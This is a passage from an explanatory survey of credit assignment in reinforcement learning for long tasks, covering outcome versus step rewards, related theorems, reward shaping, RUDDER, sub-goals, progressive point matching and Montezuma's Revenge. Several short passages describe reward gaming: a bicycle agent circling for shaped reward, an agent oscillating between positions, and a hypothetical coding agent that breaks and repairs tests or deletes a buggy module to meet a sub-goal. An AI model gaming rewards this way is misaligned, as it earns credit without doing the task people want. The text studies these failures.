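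In the second step, a candidate function could overestimate rewards early in an attempt, underestimate them later, and still match every total. The proof limits this error by using the fact that many attempts pass through the same state. Suppose the recordings contain two routes into a state and two routes out, in all four combinations. If the candidate's error differed between the two routes in, no error on a given route out could cancel both. So if the totals fit well, the error must be nearly the same on every route into the state, and nearly the same on every route out. The candidate can still shift a constant amount of reward from late steps to early ones, but this doesn't change any total. States where the argument fails must be rare in the recordings, and the new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often as the recordings do.

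### Making step rewards out of outcomes

Trainers often produce step rewards by having some policy μ finish the task several times from the point just after a step and recording how often it succeeds. This estimates the Q-function, the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following μ. Subtracting the value of s under μ gives the advantage.

Jia and colleagues prove that the subtraction matters when the trainer treats these grades as rewards and maximises their sum. For any two policies π and μ, the advantages of μ, summed over an attempt by π, average J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest true return, even if μ is a bad policy.

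Q-values have no such guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, an agent first goes to room b or room c, which pays nothing, and then picks one of two actions. The actions in b pay 1 and 0, and those in c pay 2/3 and 1/2. The grading policy μ goes to b and always picks the worse action in either room. If the agent picks the better action in whichever room it enters, its scores are:

| Room | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
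| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Using Q-values as step rewards leads the agent to room c, where it gets a third less than the best possible return. The agent is rewarded with an expected 1/2 for entering c, then rewarded again for the action inside. Advantages avoid this double counting because they measure only changes in expected return.

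The theorem guarantees that using μ's advantages as step rewards gives the right optimum, but they may still be a poor training signal. If μ almost never passes from any state, nearly all of its advantages are close to zero, so the step rewards are about as sparse as the outcome reward they came from.

### How much worse outcome rewards can be

The equivalence theorem covers only fixed recordings. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own attempts, as a language model does in reinforcement learning. The paper measures difficulty by coverability, the best state-action coverage that a single dataset could give for all candidate policies at once. When coverability is bounded, the paper's algorithm needs only about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

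Fitting rewards first and then learning from them can fail here. A badly fitted reward function may keep the learner in parts of the task where it can't gather the data needed to correct the error, in the worst case forever. Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the reward function and the value function together, favouring pairs that both fit the data and predict a high return. The learner then tries the corresponding policy and finds out whether it earns that return.

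The same paper contains a case in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. The task's length does not cause the difficulty, since it has just two steps. The learner knows exactly how actions change the state, and d parameters describe the rewards. With step rewards, a number of attempts proportional to d² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner sees only the total reward, the number needed grows exponentially in d. Chen and colleagues show that the task is then as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat unless the action points close to one unknown direction in d dimensions.

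Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, go back to fixed recordings and work out the exact price of having only totals. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so totals can reach H. To get within ε of the best return, a learner with totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With step rewards, the known minimum is of order H³/ε². So the price is one extra factor of H, or about 50 times as many attempts for a 50-step task, ignoring constants. (The H³ in the earlier bound isn't comparable, because it assumes that totals never exceed 1. On this scale it becomes H⁵, so the newer result is also an improvement.)

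The hardest case in this proof is much like the row of buttons, with one state per step, two actions and a C_sa of at most 2. There is nothing to explore, so the extra factor must come from summing H rewards into one number and from noise, since the theorem allows totals that are right only on average. With exact totals, a learner could find the better button at each step by solving a set of linear equations from roughly 50 varied attempts. An accurate verifier therefore removes part of the extra factor.

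Many pass-or-fail tests, though, require every step to succeed. The result is then the product of the step results rather than their total, so one failure makes it zero. For this case, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when C_sa is at most 2. In the button example, suppose only one sequence of 50 presses opens a lock. Random recordings will almost never contain that sequence, and every other attempt returns the same zero. By their formula, a learner would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ recorded attempts to be expected to come within 1/8 of a perfect pass rate. If each press were graded separately, a single attempt would reveal the whole sequence.

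### The critical horizon

A final result can also fail to reveal whether an early step was good because later steps blur its effect. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, assumes that each later step shrinks the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor η below 1. The signal about step t is then proportional to η^(H − t). With n attempts and an initial signal strength Δ², a learner can evaluate steps up to about this distance from the end:

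critical horizon ≈ log(n · Δ²) / log(1/η)

Emadi gives the example of a factory with 50 processing stages that tests 10,000 finished wafers. With η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, the critical horizon is 47, so the tests can't reliably reveal a fault in the first few stages. With η = 0.90 it is 72, so final testing is enough. The critical horizon grows only logarithmically with the sample size, so doubling it from 47 to 94 would take about 20 million wafers.

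Running several attempts from the same starting point, as GRPO does, doesn't help much either. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then any number of attempts is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a group of 64 is equivalent to fewer than ten. Intermediate checks do help, because the decay restarts at each one, but Emadi proves that the number needed grows at least as fast as H/log H, which is almost proportional to the task's length, H.

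How much this matters depends on why the signal fades. If later steps usually repair early mistakes, an early mistake hardly changes the pass rate, and a learner that can't detect it loses little. The signal also fades when later steps usually fail regardless of the earlier ones. In that case, a good design decision at step 3 hardly changes the pass rate at first, though it could decide the result once the agent gets better at the remaining 497 steps. This second case is more damaging, but it may improve during training as the later steps become more reliable.

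### Why the theorems agree

Side by side, the results differ mainly in what they assume:

| Result | Main assumption | Extra cost of outcome rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed data, result is a sum, low C_sa | Polynomial in H |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Fixed data, noisy totals, low C_sa | A factor of H |
| Ren and Xie, products | Every step must succeed | Up to 2^H |
| Chen and colleagues, equivalence | Learner explores, low coverability | About a factor of H |
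| Chen and colleagues, separation | Two steps, rewards with d parameters | Exponential in d |
| Emadi | Effects of early steps fade | Exponential in the distance to the end |

The lock is consistent with the equivalence theorem, even though C_sa is only 2 and the amount of data needed is still exponential. The theorem requires the result to be a sum of rewards that each depend on one state and one action. If the state is only the number of presses, the lock's result isn't such a sum. It becomes one if the state also records whether every press so far has been right, because the lock then gives a single reward for the last correct press. But random recordings reach the last press without a mistake only about once in 2⁴⁹ attempts, while the ideal policy always does, so C_sa rises to 2⁵⁰ and the coverage term now accounts for the exponential amount of data.

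Emadi makes the same point about the critical horizon, where coverage worsens exponentially with length and so falls outside the range of the equivalence theorem. In the two-step separation, coverability must also be exponentially large in d, because otherwise the positive result of Chen and colleagues would rule out the separation. Learning from step rewards remains efficient there because the learner can exploit the simple form of each reward, which is lost when the rewards are added together.

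For language models, the equivalence is weaker than it looks. At the level of tokens, the state is all the text so far, so two attempts that diverge never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. Their argument about routes into a state also doesn't help here, because each state has only one route into it. The theorem would be more useful for a coding agent if the state were the current contents of the project, which the agent can reach through many orders of edits. But the learner would then have to recognise when different histories lead to the same state.

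### Correct steps and lucky ones

A model can also receive the final reward often and still learn the wrong procedure. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when this happens in a simplified setting. At each of S steps, the model picks one operation from a fixed list, and a verifier checks only the final result. The operations never change, so the model learns only which one to pick at each step.

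For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(pass | the model picks this operation) / P(pass | it picks something else)

The expected training update for the operation is proportional to

P(picked | pass) · (1 − P(picked)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

This simplifies to P(picked | pass) − P(picked), so training reinforces an operation exactly when it is more common among passing attempts than among all attempts. The coding agent opens the right file in 50% of all attempts and 80% of passing ones. The ratio is 0.40/0.10 = 4, and the update is proportional to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, regardless of whether opening the file was right in any other sense.

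Training finds the correct sequence if, at every step, the correct operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong operation has a ratio below 1, and if this remains true as the policy improves. The number of updates needed grows with S² and with 1 + 1/α. When p₀ is small, it also grows with 1/p₀², where p₀ is the model's initial chance of picking the correct operation at the step where that chance is lowest.

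Some problems easily meet this condition. Suppose each wrong step multiplies the chance of passing by λ, the probability of recovering from it. Then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ. For λ = 0.5, this bound is 1 regardless of the task's length. But the theorem's quadratic growth is in the number of updates, which excludes failed attempts. Each update uses only passing attempts, which the trainer finds by sampling until one passes. If the model initially picks the correct step half of the time, a 50-step task with λ = 0.5 has a pass rate of 0.75⁵⁰, so each passing attempt takes about 1.8 million tries on average.

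Training on parity problems fails in the opposite way. The model has to learn which bits of a string of +1s and −1s to multiply together. Any wrong selection of bits gives the right answer half the time, so rewards are plentiful from the start. But a correct choice about one bit only helps if all the other choices are correct too, so α is 1/2^(d − 1) for d bits. With 50 bits, the attempts that pass look almost exactly like the ones that fail. Even when many attempts pass, then, the reward may not contain a usable signal.

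In another example, training settles on the wrong procedure. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 always passes, while writing 2, 2 passes only if the prompt was 1. If the model writes a 1 with probability p at each step, then starting with a 1 leads to a pass with probability p, and starting with a 2 leads to a pass with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with a 1 is therefore more likely to pass only if p is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model starting above this threshold reaches a 100% pass rate, while one starting below it converges to 50%, even with unlimited data in every update. At p = 0.3 the initial pass rate is 33.5%, so the trainer would see it rise towards 50% while the model unlearned the correct rule. This happens even though the verifier makes no errors, because below the threshold the wrong rule is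 rewarded more often.

### Learning to judge steps from verdicts

Outcome rewards can sometimes teach a model to judge steps without anyone labelling them. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to check solutions. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and says whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if this final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, so the step marks don't affect the reward.

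They became much more accurate anyway. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Training on 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 63.8 to 77.7 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's from 60.3 to 85.2. Two earlier methods that learn step scores from outcomes scored below 30 with the same amount of data. On a benchmark of agent trajectories, the average gains for three models were only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and one model got worse on one of the four tasks.

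Fan and colleagues explain the transfer with a bound on how much the model's written reasoning must reveal about the validity of the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning − uncertainty left by wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict when all step labels are known

Each term on the right corresponds to a way the method can fail. If the model can guess the verdict from superficial features of the solution, it doesn't need to check the steps. If training doesn't make its verdicts accurate, the bound guarantees little. And if valid steps don't determine whether the attempt succeeds, the model can get better at verdicts without getting better at steps. This could explain the smaller gains on agent tasks, where an agent can recover from a bad step. The paper adds that, in practice, a weak model may be unable to put what it needs to know into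 step-by-step reasoning.

The bound is too weak to explain the results on its own. A verdict is either yes or no, so the right-hand side cannot exceed one bit, however many steps the solution has. A model could supply that bit by solving the problem independently and comparing the final answers, which would show whether the solution contained a mistake but not where. The evidence that outcome training teaches a model to locate mistakes comes from the ProcessBench scores, and the theorem only makes those scores less surprising.

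### From the worst case to a pretrained model

An exponential lower bound means no method can succeed on every problem in some family. For the lock, the family contains all 2⁵⁰ codes, and the learner has no reason to favor any of them. A pretrained model is rarely in that position, because it was trained on a great deal of code and assigns much higher probability to some edits than to others as possible fixes for a bug.

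The original model's coverage can be good even on long tasks. Suppose the target policy is the model's own behaviour with the failed attempts removed. If the same actions always have the same effects, this policy produces each passing attempt 1/p times as often as the original model, where p is the pass rate, which the theorems don't determine. C_traj is therefore exactly 1/p. At a pass rate of 25% it is 4, whether an attempt takes 50 tokens or 131,000.

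The positive theorems don't apply directly to GRPO either. Their learners search through sets of reward and value functions for the best fit, and Chen and colleagues describe the optimisation in their main algorithm as computationally inefficient. GRPO doesn't do this search, so a proof that the data contain enough information doesn't show that GRPO will extract it.

The task-advantage ratio is closer to something a trainer could check, though Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure or predict it in real language models. One way to measure it would be to restart the agent many times from the same step with each of two choices and compare the pass rates. About 30 restarts per choice would usually be enough to tell a 40% pass rate from a 10% one. Telling 26% from 25% would take about 30,000 restarts per choice, and for an early step in a 500-step task, each restart takes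 nearly as much compute as a full attempt.

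## Theory: how shaping and sub-goals bring a distant reward closer

Restarting an agent thousands of times from the same step measures what that step is worth, but doing this for every step of a long task takes too much compute. Older reinforcement learning methods bring a distant reward closer with less compute. The agent can learn to predict the reward and then learn from its own predictions. The trainer can add rewards for progress. The agent can also work towards sub-goals, each close enough to treat as a short task.

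### Learning from predictions

Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the estimate for s moves part of the way towards the reward plus the estimate for s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate α sets how far it moves. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and for now it is 1.

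Suppose every attempt passes through five states, A to E, and earns a reward of 1 on leaving E. All estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5:

| After attempt | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In the first attempt, only the step out of E gives a reward, so only E's estimate changes. In the second, the step from D to E still gives none, but E's estimate is now 0.5, so D's rises to 0.25. With each attempt, the reward begins to affect the estimate of one earlier state, and its initial effect there is smaller.

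With a fixed learning rate α, the first state's estimate takes about H/α successful attempts to reach half its true value, or about 500 for 50 steps at α = 0.1. If α instead shrinks as 1/n after n attempts, so that each estimate is a plain average of its past targets, the number of attempts grows roughly as e^H, to about 10²¹ for 50 steps. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result, that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay.

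REINFORCE avoids the wait, but its updates are noisier. Temporal-difference learning helps once some estimates are good. If D's estimate is accurate, an attempt that finds a new route to D gets credit for it immediately, as it would with PPO's critic. This requires attempts to pass through the same states, or states similar enough for a critic to treat alike.

A discount factor γ below 1 limits how far back a reward can reach. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the usual measure of how many steps ahead an agent effectively looks. A reward that far away keeps about 37% of its value. At γ = 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps. At the start of the attempt, the coding agent's reward would still count for 61% if it came after 50 steps, but for only 0.7% if it came after 500, so an immediate reward of 0.01 would outweigh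 it.

Raising γ to 0.999 brings the discounted value of the 500-step reward back to 61%, but the estimates then include noise from ten times as many later steps. The effect of γ also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, a γ of 0.99 would leave almost none of the reward over an attempt of 131,000 tokens.

None of this helps before the first success. If no attempt has ever earned a reward, every estimate stays at zero.

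### Adding rewards for progress

A trainer who knows roughly what progress looks like can reward it directly, but such reward shaping is easy to get wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

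Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal has a reward of 100. Going straight from the first position to the goal therefore gives a total of 97. If the trainer adds 3 to each forward move between positions, the total rises to 106. But moving forward once and back once now gives a net reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the agent can accumulate unlimited reward by moving back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

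The same thing can happen wherever progress is reversible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot soccer player whose reward for getting the ball outweighs its reward for scoring. A coding agent that earns a reward for every test it turns from failing to passing could break and repair the same test indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The trainer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

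F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for each forward move and subtract 3 for each backward one. Moving forward and back once therefore still gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

The general proof takes one line. Over an attempt that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards, discounted, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

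Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best, as does the rest of the ranking.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form may lead to a worse policy. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history rather than only the current state. A trainer can therefore base the potential on how many sub-goals the agent has reached so far.

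The condition on final states matters because of how shaping rewards cancel. Each step's shaping reward subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Many trainers also cut attempts off after a fixed number of steps, which adds a term to the return that depends on where the agent stopped, according to *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024). An agent could maximise that return by ending in a state that merely looks promising.

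### Why GRPO gains nothing from safe shaping

If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, shaping changes an attempt's total return only by −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. The eight attempts in a GRPO group start from the same bug report, so their returns change by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the change. If all eight attempts fail, their returns are still equal and the model learns nothing from them.

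*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) similarly observes that when a task gives reward only for reaching a goal, all attempts that miss the goal get the same return. Its method therefore keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee to learn faster.

Safe shaping helps methods that respond to individual rewards before the attempt ends. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q-values start from the potential. With good potentials, the agent in the five-state chain would not have to wait for information to pass slowly from E back to A. A potential is in effect a guess at the value function, so shaping helps more when the guess is more accurate.

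Even a crude guess can be useful. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, which Klassen describes, an agent on a grid must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, at a cost of 1 per step. The potential is

Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, collecting the first flag raises the potential from −36 to −28. The formula only counts sub-goals, so it gives no guidance between one flag and the next.

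A trainer could also use a learned value estimate as the potential, but such estimates change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. The potentials cancel only if the amount added on arriving in a state equals the amount subtracted on leaving it.

### Moving the reward itself

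Shaping leaves the final reward where it is. RUDDER instead spreads that reward over the steps that earned it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same as long as the total for every attempt does. In the ideal case, the expected reward for a step is the change in the Q-value since the previous step:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

An action then earns everything it is worth immediately, and the expected reward from all later steps is zero.

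To approximate this, RUDDER trains a neural network on completed attempts to predict the final return, and it rewards each step with the change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction for the coding agent rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when the agent opens the right file, stays there for 27 steps, and drops to zero when the agent breaks another function. Opening the file receives +0.15, the steps in between receive nothing, and the bad edit receives −0.40. However, later states can make earlier ones redundant. If the finished patch alone is enough to predict the result, the network may not use the steps that led to it.

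On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER was exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning and reward shaping. They argue that potential-based shaping can remain slow because it keeps the original reward at the end. Shaping can be slow when the potential is poor, but a potential equal to the policy's value function would reduce the expected future reward to zero, as RUDDER aims to.

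*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two later, simpler methods. One fits step rewards to the observed total by least squares, much like the procedure that Jia and colleagues analysed. The other gives every step an equal share of the return.

All these methods can only redistribute rewards that the agent has already received. After a million failures, the network correctly predicts zero reward at every step, so there is no reward to redistribute. An agent that has never succeeded needs information from another source, such as sub-goals.

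### Managers and workers

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task between levels. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1992, a manager sets a sub-goal and a worker chooses the actions to reach it. The manager rewards the worker for reaching the sub-goal, whether or not this helps with the overall task. The manager's own reward depends on the overall task, so it learns when a sub-goal was a bad choice.

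Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh generalized the idea in 1999 with options. An option, or macro action, consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. A higher-level policy chooses an option as a single decision. If an option runs for k steps, collects reward R and ends in state s′, the temporal-difference update moves the value estimate towards R + γᵏ · V(s′).

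If ten options of 50 steps each make up a 500-step task, updates have to carry information about the reward back over 10 decisions instead of 500. The final reward is still discounted by γ⁵⁰⁰, because the discount applies to every step within an option, so a trainer who wants that reward to matter at the start still has to choose a γ close to 1.

Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025), in *SCOPE*, use a manager and a worker, which they call an employee, in TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft. The agent has to craft an item from ingredients, often by making several intermediate items first. Lu and colleagues define success for each level separately:

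| Level | What it chooses | Weight in training if successful | Weight if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Game commands | 1 / number of commands, for reaching the sub-goal | 0 |
| Manager | Sub-goals | 1 / number of sub-goals, for crafting the final item | 0 |

Dividing by length favours short solutions at both levels. A language model wrote the program that checks the sub-goals from example games. The system succeeded in 56% of games, compared with 52% for an earlier agent built on a language model. Both were hierarchical, so the comparison doesn't measure what the hierarchy contributed.

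### How much sub-goals can save

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and only one sequence is right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent that guesses at random needs about a million attempts on average to succeed.

With a sub-goal after every five choices and a check that shows whether the agent has reached it, each segment has 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences and takes about 32 attempts. Four segments take about 4 × 32 = 128 segment attempts, each a quarter as long as a full attempt.

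Most of the saving comes from the first few checks:

| Segments | Choices per segment | Segment attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 |

A single check at the halfway point reduces the search by a factor of 512. Checking every choice is no better than checking every second one. In this example, a few well-placed checks provide nearly all the benefit, which suggests that a long task may not need a reward for every step. For a pretrained model, which doesn't guess at random, the same calculation applies with 1/q in place of 2, where q is the probability that the model gets each choice right.

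The spacing of sub-goals matters as much as their number. If the four segments contain 2, 2, 2 and 14 choices, the search takes 3 × 4 + 2¹⁴ = 16,396 attempts, nearly all of them in the longest segment. A sub-goal that the worker can't reach is as useless as an unreachable final goal. Lu and colleagues deal with this during the manager's training by running the worker on each proposed sub-goal. If the worker doesn't reach the sub-goal within a step limit, the manager's state stays the same and the plan makes no progress.

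The sub-goals must also be on a path to a good solution. "The program compiles again" is a plausible sub-goal for a coding agent, but the agent can reach it by deleting the module with the bug. A worker that learns this shortcut earns its reward every time, even though the program never passes the final tests. The manager could learn from those failures to set different sub-goals, but it would then have to search among possible plans, and there are 10,000 of them if it chooses from ten sub-goals at each of four decisions.

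Even a low error rate in checking can make an agent's plan fail, because wrong attempts greatly outnumber right ones. Suppose the check on a five-choice segment accepts every right sequence but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. There are 31 wrong sequences for each right one, so only 39% of accepted segments are right. The chance that all four segments of the plan are right is then 0.39⁴, or about 2%.

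Finally, the agent must be able to resume from a sub-goal. If it can save its state after each segment, the search takes 128 × 5 = 640 choices. If it has to start over each time but can repeat what it has learned without error, the attempts get longer and the total rises to 32 × (5 + 10 + 15 + 20) = 1,600 choices, still a small number. Resuming becomes a problem when the agent can't reliably repeat the earlier segments. A coding agent can usually restore a saved copy of the project, but an agent that has sent an email or made a purchase can't undo it.

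Hierarchy therefore requires a trainer to judge unfinished work as well as the finished result. Besides the one verifier that an outcome reward needs, a task with four sub-goals needs checks that accurately show whether partial work is on a path to success. This is easy in crafting games, where a program can look for an item in the inventory. In software, a half-finished program may have no test of its own, even if the finished program has excellent tests.

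### Progressive point matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) combines sub-goals with shaping in a form that works with GRPO. For each training problem, a language model lists the intermediate results, such as lemmas in a proof, that appear in a reference solution. The paper calls these results reasoning points. φ is the number of points that an attempt has reached so far, and the reward for each segment is the increase in φ during that segment.

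Under a rule called shortcutting, a point also counts as reached once the agent has reached the points that depend on it. The final answer depends on every other point, so an agent that solves the problem by a different route still receives full credit.

This is potential-based shaping, with the number of points reached as the potential, except that a failed attempt keeps its accumulated potential at the end. This departure from the safe form lets GRPO learn from a group of eight failures, because an attempt that reached six points now has a higher return than one that reached two.

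Keeping the final potential can generally change which policy is best, but Fu and colleagues prove that it doesn't if some policy reaches the goal every time. The rewards in an attempt add up to the final value of φ, which can't exceed the number of points n, and shortcutting ensures that any attempt that reaches the goal gets n. The policies with the highest expected reward are therefore exactly those that always reach the goal, as with an outcome reward. They describe this as enabling convergence to the optimal policy, but the proof shows only which policies are best, not that training finds one or how long that would take.

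On hard problems, where no available policy succeeds every time, point matching can favour a policy with a lower pass rate. Suppose a problem has ten points. One policy reaches all ten and solves the problem in 40% of attempts, but reaches none in the rest, so it averages four points. Another always reaches nine points but never the answer. Point matching favours the second policy, although its pass rate is zero.

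### Signal and noise

Fu and colleagues also calculate how the signal-to-noise ratio of the update, its average size divided by its standard deviation, changes with n. They assume that the agent reaches each point with the same probability p once it has reached the points before it. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows as 1 divided by the square of the ratio, which gives the last column for p = 0.5:

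| Reward | Ratio grows as | Attempts needed when n rises from 8 to 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | p^(n/2) | 65,536 times as many |
| Share of points, same credit for the whole attempt | 1/√n | 3 times as many |
| Points credited by turn, each depends on the last | Constant | The same number |
| Points credited by turn, all independent | √n | A third as many |

Most of the improvement comes from partial credit, which replaces exponential growth with slow growth. Crediting each turn separately then removes the noise from other turns. When the points are independent, a longer attempt even helps, because it contains more separate experiments.

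The constant ratio for a chain of dependent points is less useful than it looks, because most of the signal is about the first few steps. At p = 0.5, the agent reaches about one point per attempt on average, however long the chain is. It reaches the 20th point only about once in a million attempts, so the update contains almost no signal about that step. The agent has to become reliable at the earlier steps before it can learn the later ones, somewhat as with the longer tasks in Huang and colleagues' relay.

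### Experiments with point matching

Fu and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial tasks. In one, a model solves a series of unrelated arithmetic puzzles. In the other, it applies a series of operations to a matrix, each using the result of the previous one. They chose steps that were easy to verify so that judging errors would matter less, although a language model still judged the matrix task. Models learned faster with point matching than with an outcome reward on both tasks, and the advantage grew with the number of steps. As the theory predicts, the advantage grew more slowly on the matrix task.

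A third set of tasks consisted of generated word problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations. Here a Gemini model judged which points each quarter of an attempt had reached. After 400 million tokens of training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had these success rates:

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome | 68% | 8% | 9% |
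| Correctness of each step | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Points, whole attempt | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Points, by segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

On the shortest problems, outcome rewards did slightly better than crediting points by segment. The longer problems needed both partial credit and separate credit for each segment. Rewarding logically correct steps didn't help on the longer problems, probably because a step can be correct without making progress toward the answer.

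The gain at 24 operations also depended on two details of training. The method added the outcome reward to the reward for points, and without the outcome reward the success rate fell to 6%, about the same as the base model's. The points clearly helped when combined with the outcome reward, but they couldn't replace it on these problems. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, also reduced the success rate, to 7%.

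The hardest test used 382 mathematics problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Outcome training almost never had a usable attempt, and the pass rate stayed at 0.4%. Point matching could use about 95% of attempts and raised the pass rate to 3.5% for a model trained with about 4,000 tokens per attempt and evaluated with about 16,000. The best competing method, which puts the beginning of a solution in the prompt, reached 1.2%. On a broader set of mathematics problems, where outcome rewards already gave some signal, point matching beat GRPO by 2.5 percentage points on one competition and trailed it by the same amount on another.

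The judge in these mathematics experiments was again a language model. Fu and colleagues tuned its instructions so that the number of matched points rose with the policy's chance of solving the problem from that stage. This is a sensible test of a sub-goal checker because it compares the checker's judgments with later success. But the checker needs a reference solution for every training problem, so point matching can bring a distant reward closer on problems a model has never solved only if a person or a stronger model has already solved them.

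## Experiments in games and simulated control

Researchers who trained agents on games and simulated robots often had no solutions for the agents to copy, but they had nearly perfect verifiers. A game program keeps score without error, and a simulator can compare an object's position with its target using very little computation. Agents still failed to learn some of these tasks for years, which suggests that an easy check is not enough to make a task trainable.

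Most of the experiments date from 2015 to 2020, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The experiments are still useful because the agents began with random behaviour, so prior knowledge could not make up for rare rewards.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps. To earn the first 100 points, the explorer has to climb down several ladders, get past a moving skull and pick up a key. Opening a door with the key earns another 300.

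The standard method at the time was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action from the screen image. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that DQN scored 0 on this game, although it beat human players at many other Atari games. The best system the paper cites, a version of DQN called Gorila, averaged 4.16 points, equivalent to picking up the key in one game out of 24.

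DQN failed because its agent never reached a rewarding state while exploring, as *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that UCT, a search method that simulates possible moves before choosing one, also scored 0, so the problem wasn't specific to neural networks.

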